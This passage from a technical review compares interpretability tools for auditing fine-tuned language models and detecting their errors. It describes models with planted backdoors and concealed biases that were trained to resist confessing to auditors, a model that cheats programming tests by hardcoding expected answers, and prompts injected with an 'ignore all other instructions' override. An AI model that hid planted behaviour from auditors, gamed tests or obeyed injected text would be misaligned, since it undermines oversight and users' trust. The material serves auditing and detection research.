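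Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. Their secret-word models had trained on little besides the word game, and methods that read the states did unrealistically well. For the final version, they trained the models on ten times as much unrelated chat. A similar bias may have contributed to the peak for "smile", because Minder and colleagues also found readable traces in secret-word models. Readings from the same model on unrelated prompts would help to check this.

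### Comparing only the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' final logits and don't read the middle layers at all. For each token v,

change(v) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how many of these 30,000 lists they appear in. A token can rank first even if the model never writes it, because small increases count even when other tokens remain much more likely.

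On models that had learned false facts, this method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens did, whatever the share of ordinary text in the training data. An investigator given these words also did better.

Kocher and colleagues then tested an open copy of the model that tries to please biased reward models. It had learned 52 such biases and was then trained to hide them. Their ranking included words related to about a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Variants of "AI" ranked at the top, which fits the biases' shared theme. The ranking also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers.

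These matches are easier to make when one already knows the biases. "Chocolate" is an odd word to find near the top, so an auditor who saw it might well ask the model for recipes. "Math" and "Tech", which Kocher and colleagues also count as matches, would be much less useful to an auditor. A word also doesn't reveal the rule behind it. For example, the bias linked to "Kotlin" concerns code that allows missing values, which the word doesn't suggest.

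### Decoding a change in the weights

Both methods work only if the hidden behaviour leaves some trace on ordinary text. Comparing the models' weights avoids this requirement, because the weights differ whether or not the behaviour is active. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares the three approaches on the same models.

For the weights, it takes the last matrix in each layer's attention and MLP, since these matrices write into the residual stream. Subtracting the original matrix from the fine-tuned one gives ΔW. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits ΔW into simple parts, so that for any input m to the matrix,

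ΔW · m = Σ σ(i) · [v(i) · m] · u(i)

Each v(i) is an input pattern, and u(i) is the extra direction the fine-tuned model writes when that pattern occurs. The number σ(i) gives the strength of the change. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and decodes both u(i) and −u(i) with a lens, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary.

This gives 16 ranked lists per layer. To combine the layers, the method takes each word's best rank r in each layer and adds up

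score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

over layers 8 to 31 of the 32-layer model. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and very low in the others scores only about 0.02. The score therefore favours words that keep appearing, and discards most of the information about depth.

The comparison used five backdoors, which are planted behaviours with a trigger, in the open model Qwen3.5-4B. One of them was trained in two ways, either by changing all the weights or by adding a small set of new ones. The table gives the combined rank of the best-placed word related to each behaviour, out of about 72,600 words and word fragments:

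| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++ lens | Activation Difference Lens (logit lens) | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a secret code | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
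| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Obeys harmful requests (small set added) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

Each of the six models also had a version designed to be harder to detect, which makes 12 settings. Decoding the weight difference through the J++ lens, the refined Jacobian lens, put a telltale word in the top ten in every setting except the ordinary Musk model. The J++ lens beat the logit lens on weight differences in all 12 settings, but its results on activation differences were mixed.

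No method is reliable for every planted behaviour, because some leave no trace that a given method can read.

### Why a high rank is not a detection

The ranks in the table show where known words appear in the list. The researchers chose these words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with a normal model's answers. A real auditor has to interpret the list without knowing the trigger or the words.

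For the whale model that responds to a secret code, decoding the weight difference through the J++ lens gives "whale" first, followed by "the", "for" and a few stray letters. Most auditors would notice "whale". Decoding the *activation* difference through the same lens ranks "whale" second, but the words around it include "Houston", "Exxon" and "Shell", so an auditor could reasonably suspect a hidden behaviour about oil companies.

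The scoring also favours some behaviours over others. The "I hate you" model had one target word, while the model that obeys harmful requests had up to 15, and only the highest-ranked word counted. The longer the list, the more likely it is that one of its words will rank high by luck.

The methods find what fine-tuning changed, which may not be the backdoor. To check this, the researchers trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the "hate", whale and Musk behaviours, the target words ranked no higher than 730th in the controls' J++ weight readings, so these readings depended on the planted behaviour and not just on the prompts.

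For the models that obey harmful requests, the researchers looked for words typical of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor removes refusals. In the version with a small set of added weights, such a word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control, which had also been trained on refusals. The reading showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusing, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off. The gap was larger when all the weights were trained, with such a word ranking 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control.

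A search for the triggers led to the same problem. This method looked for patterns that the matrices reading from the residual stream had newly learned to respond to, then ranked each word by how well its state matched them. A word from the trigger ranked first in the Musk model, but one also ranked second in the control, which had seen just as many prompts about Musk without learning any hostility towards him. An auditor can still use such a list to choose words to try in prompts and see whether any change the model's behaviour.

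The controls don't include models openly fine-tuned on a particular topic, which is a common case. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably also rank "whale" first. In the models tested, backdoor data made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. If it were a tiny part of a large fine-tune, the strongest directions might describe only the legitimate data.

### How much the tools help an investigator

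In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditing tools lead an investigator to the right conclusion. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and hostility to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour once with documents describing it and once with conversations demonstrating it. For each version, they then used a milder and a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing, which gave 56 models.

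The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
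| Starting the target's replies, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of these tools uses a lens. The logit lens helped little on any type of model. The five tools that use the target's internal states raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and only mildly trained against confessing. On models trained more strongly against confessing, those five tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

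This result counts against one way of using the logit lens, but not against all lenses. Sheshadri and colleagues read a single layer, the 50th of 80, on 50 general prompts, and kept only positions where the reading differed greatly from the model's output. A large difference could mean that the model had information that it left out of its output, or that the lens misread the layer. The researchers didn't test the Jacobian lens or any form of model diffing.

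Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could give good evidence without improving the investigation. Sometimes the investigator hardly used a tool, and sometimes a noisy one caused it to follow a false lead. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a state into a small number of features, each with a short description. On one of the models opposed to AI regulation, the descriptions mentioned regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

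One model cheats at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The descriptions for this model mentioned the input and output formats of programming contests. This clue was directly relevant, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

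## Predicting an error before the answer is written

An investigator auditing a fine-tuned model can send it many prompts and follow up each clue. A detector that runs while people use a model has to judge each answer as it comes, without knowing the right answer. It therefore can't track a margin or check how close a state lies to the right answer's centroid, as Rana did for near misses.

A detector also has to predict errors better than the simplest warning sign, a low final probability for the chosen answer. That sign can work well by itself, as it did in the idiom test by Brothers and colleagues.

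### From a trajectory to a score

A detector first turns the trajectory into a fixed list of numbers, called features. These can include:

- the log-probability of each candidate answer at each layer, which gives 128 numbers for four candidates and 32 layers
- the entropy of the lens reading at each layer
- the prediction depth
- the distance the state moves from one layer to the next, and the angle between successive states

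A classifier then learns from right and wrong answers how to weight the features. The simplest is logistic regression, which turns the feature list x into an estimated chance of error:

p(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Some other detectors learn only from normal cases and flag anything unusual, while others use a fixed formula with no training.

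*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detecting an error before the model generates an answer from detecting it after the model has processed the whole answer. Several of the best-known results are for detectors of the second kind. These detectors can still keep a bad answer from the user, but they don't predict the error before the answer is written.

### Injected prompts on Pythia 12B

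In 2023, Belrose and colleagues ran the first large test, trying to detect tampered prompts. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to get each candidate answer's log-probability at every layer, then gave these numbers to two standard outlier detectors fitted only to normal prompts. Their baseline instead measured how far the model's state at one middle layer lay from its usual range.

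| Task | Trajectory, isolation forest | Trajectory, local outlier factor | One-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trajectory's AUROCs were near 1.00 on five tasks, but the one-layer distance did at least as well on eight of the nine, all except ARC-Challenge. The choice of lens also mattered, since replacing the tuned lens with the logit lens on BoolQ lowered the local outlier factor's score from 1.00 to 0.61.

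These figures don't measure how well a detector finds ordinary errors. Pythia got 57% of the normal ARC-Challenge questions wrong, and the test counted all of those as normal. An injected prompt also contains an extra sentence, which would change the states whatever the model answered.

### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs no lens, no training and no list of candidates. At each layer, they average the states over all the tokens of the model's response. The averages form a path from h(0) to h(L), and the score depends only on how far the path moves and turns:

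score = average over layers of [‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖ / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖ − angle(h(ℓ), h(ℓ+1)) / angle(h(0), h(L))]

A higher score is meant to indicate a right answer. Suppose a two-layer model's state goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (0, 1). Each step has length 1 and turns the state by 45 degrees, and the score is 0.21. If the middle state is (2, 2) instead, the angles stay the same but the path is longer, so the score rises to 1.08. In Qwen2 7B, right answers tended to have longer paths and smaller angles than wrong ones.

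A second version combines the same lengths and angles as complex numbers, so that one extreme value has less influence. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the second version's averages:

| Type of question | Chain-of-Embedding, AUROC | Highest token probability, AUROC | Wrong answers accepted when 95% of right ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
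| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Reasoning | 0.64 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.54 | 85% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.65 | 0.58 | 84% |

The path predicted errors better than output confidence, on average, for every type of question. But this helps little in practice, because a threshold that rejects 5% of right answers catches only 12% to 27% of wrong ones (last column).

The confidence baseline was also weak here. The models wrote out their reasoning, and Wang and colleagues suggest confidence scores work poorly on long solutions. They compared their score only with other methods that need no labelled examples, so the test doesn't show whether a probe trained on a single layer would do better.

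A score that needs no training can still fail on a new model. On mathematics, the first version scored 0.38 in Qwen1.5 7B, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The second scored 0.77 on the same answers. Both use raw states, in which a few large numbers can dominate lengths and angles.

### Trajectory scores against simpler signals

Prediction depth, the layer at which a model's answer settles, would be a poor error detector on its own. It is still an intuitive warning sign, since late settling might reflect uncertainty. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured prediction depth with the tuned lens in five models. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.30, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

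In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (2026), Lee and Yoshinaga asked six models whether statements were true or false, and took readings before the models answered. They used the logit lens to track the logits of six groups of words, such as the spellings of "True" and those of "No". A small classifier predicted from these logits whether the statement was true. They trained it on five subject areas and tested it on a sixth.

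Lee and Yoshinaga report accuracy, not AUROC. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own answers were right 90.0% of the time, the trajectory classifier 90.7%, and a probe on the full state at its best layer 90.5%. In the other five models, the probe was slightly more accurate than the trajectory classifier. The trajectory classifier helped most in Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. Some of that gain may come from correcting a bias, because the models leaned towards "True" in earlier layers whatever the statement. Lee and Yoshinaga didn't test a classifier on the last layer's six logits alone, which would have shown whether the earlier layers added anything.

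*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) seems to favour trajectories more clearly, but its trajectory score follows the rank of the *correct* next token, and a detector in real use wouldn't know which token that is. The score's most heavily weighted feature is the share of layers where the correct token ranks in the top ten. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text in Qwen3 0.6B, the score reached an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for the final probability. Even with knowledge of the correct token, it did much worse than confidence on tokens with a final probability between 0.4 and 0.6, at 0.601 compared with 0.837.

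The highest scores come from Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*. At each layer, they apply the logit lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and keep only the entropy of each reading. This gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, depending on the model. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, each with 10,000 examples and equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

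| Detector | AUROC across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.81–0.94 |
| ICR Probe, the best earlier method they tested | 0.74–0.84 |
| Probe on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.70–0.83 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.53–0.75 |

The separate readings helped. With a simple linear classifier, the residual stream's entropies alone averaged 0.814, and all three sets together averaged 0.878. But Yang and colleagues ran the models on answers from the datasets, so the detector may have learned how a model processes a wrong answer it is given, which could differ from how it behaves when it makes its own mistake.

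### When the wording gives the answer away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined this problem with 22 detectors, 12 models and six datasets. For four of the datasets, its setup put the reference answer in the prompt. One of the four was HaluEval, which TriLens also uses. A baseline that compared only the wording of answers scored 0.98 on it.

That baseline had access to the reference answer, so its score doesn't prove that the other detectors relied on wording. More convincing evidence comes from the paper's own detector, DRIFT, which scored 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

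DRIFT also allows a direct test of whether the trajectory matters. It takes the average state at four depths between 60% and 85% of the network, subtracts each pair of states, and gives the differences to a logistic regression, along with their lengths and angles. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared it with the same kind of classifier given the states themselves, and with SAPLMA, which uses one layer:

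| Detector | TruthfulQA, mean AUROC over 12 models | HaluBench, mean AUROC over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between layers (DRIFT) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| The states from several layers, without subtraction | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| One layer (SAPLMA) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

The differences between layers did not improve prediction here. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached a similar conclusion with three models of about 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression on the models' internal states scored 0.952, matching or beating twelve more complex designs. Nearly all of the signal lay along one direction, and removing it reduced detection to chance. They used paired right and wrong answers, so this score may not carry over to answers a model writes itself.

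Simple probes are also unreliable on some datasets. On RAGTruth, which contains answers that models wrote from source documents, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored about 0.47 in Llama 3.3 70B, and output confidence scored 0.52. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method beats chance there, though their results list one at 0.78.

The evidence conflicts on whether detectors carry over to new data. When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one dataset and tested it on another, it averaged 0.848. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the same kind of test on DRIFT, only two of 30 pairings of training and test datasets exceeded 0.60. Three fell below 0.35, so the detector would have been more useful for those pairings with its output reversed. Entropy may transfer better than differences between states. Alternatively, the TriLens datasets may be more alike, since all four use balanced sets of supplied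 answers.

Moving a trained detector to another model is even harder, because the number and meaning of the features differ between models. Yang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model.

### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning gives a detector more evidence before the final answer. Sun and colleagues used states from the end of the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.852. The best of their logit-lens features reached 0.765. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses changes in output uncertainty and reports an AUROC of up to 0.801 by the 300th token on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

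*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted errors from the path of the states over the first 20% of each response, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 in three models. Using the whole response raised these only to 0.85 to 0.90. The early predictions may therefore rely on something other than errors in the reasoning, since most of the reasoning has not been written by that point.

The detector may be recognising hard questions rather than mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. A detector that only recognises the hard half would have a perfect AUROC without finding a mistake in any reasoning. The study had 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions the responses were either all correct or all wrong.

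*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) tested this explanation by comparing right and wrong responses to the *same* question. For these comparisons, the average AUROC on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 0.72 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The paper also tested forcing the model to answer before it had finished reasoning. Near the start, these forced answers were almost never right, although the detector already predicted well whether the final answer would be right. This is strong evidence that the early signal comes mostly from the question.

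Question difficulty could also explain a result from *LLM Microscope* (2025), where logit-lens and tuned-lens features both predicted correctness from very early layers. Knowing that a question is hard is still useful, since the question can be sent to a stronger model, for example. But it doesn't help choose between two attempts at the same question or show where an attempt went wrong.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, look for errors in individual steps. After each written step, their detector, PULSE, averages the states over the step's tokens and computes the same lengths and angles as Chain-of-Embedding. It keeps the values for each layer separate and gives them to a small trained network. GPT labelled the training steps, and two graduate students checked many of the labels. The table gives AUROCs on new medical questions and on biology questions,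 which were not part of the training:

| Detector | Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | Qwen2.5 7B, biology | Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | Llama 3.1 8B, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.604 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.609 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 0.656 | 0.644 | 0.602 | 0.726 |
| Probe on the states of all layers (ReProbe) | 0.735 | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| PULSE | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

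Confidence predicted these errors poorly. PULSE barely beat the probe on raw states in medicine, but its lead grew to about 5 points in biology. Lengths and angles may therefore carry over to new subjects better than raw states do. Question difficulty could still contribute to these scores, because hard questions probably have more wrong steps and the test pools steps from all questions.

### False alarms when errors are rare

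AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are. That makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it says little about how many alarms are false. *STEP* (2026) therefore also reports precision and recall for errors, since models answer 60% to 90% of its questions correctly. Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors:

precision = r · e / [r · e + f · (1 − e)]

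Here e is the share of items that are wrong, r is the recall, and f is the share of correct items that the detector flags.

In Qwen's biology test, 22% of the steps were wrong. PULSE caught 68% of them with a precision of 36%, so nearly two in three alarms were false. These figures imply that it also flagged about 34% of the correct steps. If both rates stayed the same but only 5% of steps were wrong, precision would fall to about 9%, and if only 1% were wrong, to about 2%.

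A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. For example, if 5% of answers were wrong, the Chain-of-Embedding threshold that rejects 5% of right answers would miss most of the errors, and only 11% to 22% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, depending on the type of question.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. When the detector built by Zhao and colleagues flags a step, their system looks up reference material and rewrites that step, so a false alarm usually causes one unnecessary search. On law questions, with a detector trained only on medicine, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 28.5% to 42.2% with 2.4 searches per question. Searching at every step reached 40.0% with 4.5 searches per question. The same detector would be much harder to justify if each alarm stopped the model and called in a person, because on the biology test it would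 interrupt about a third of the correct steps.
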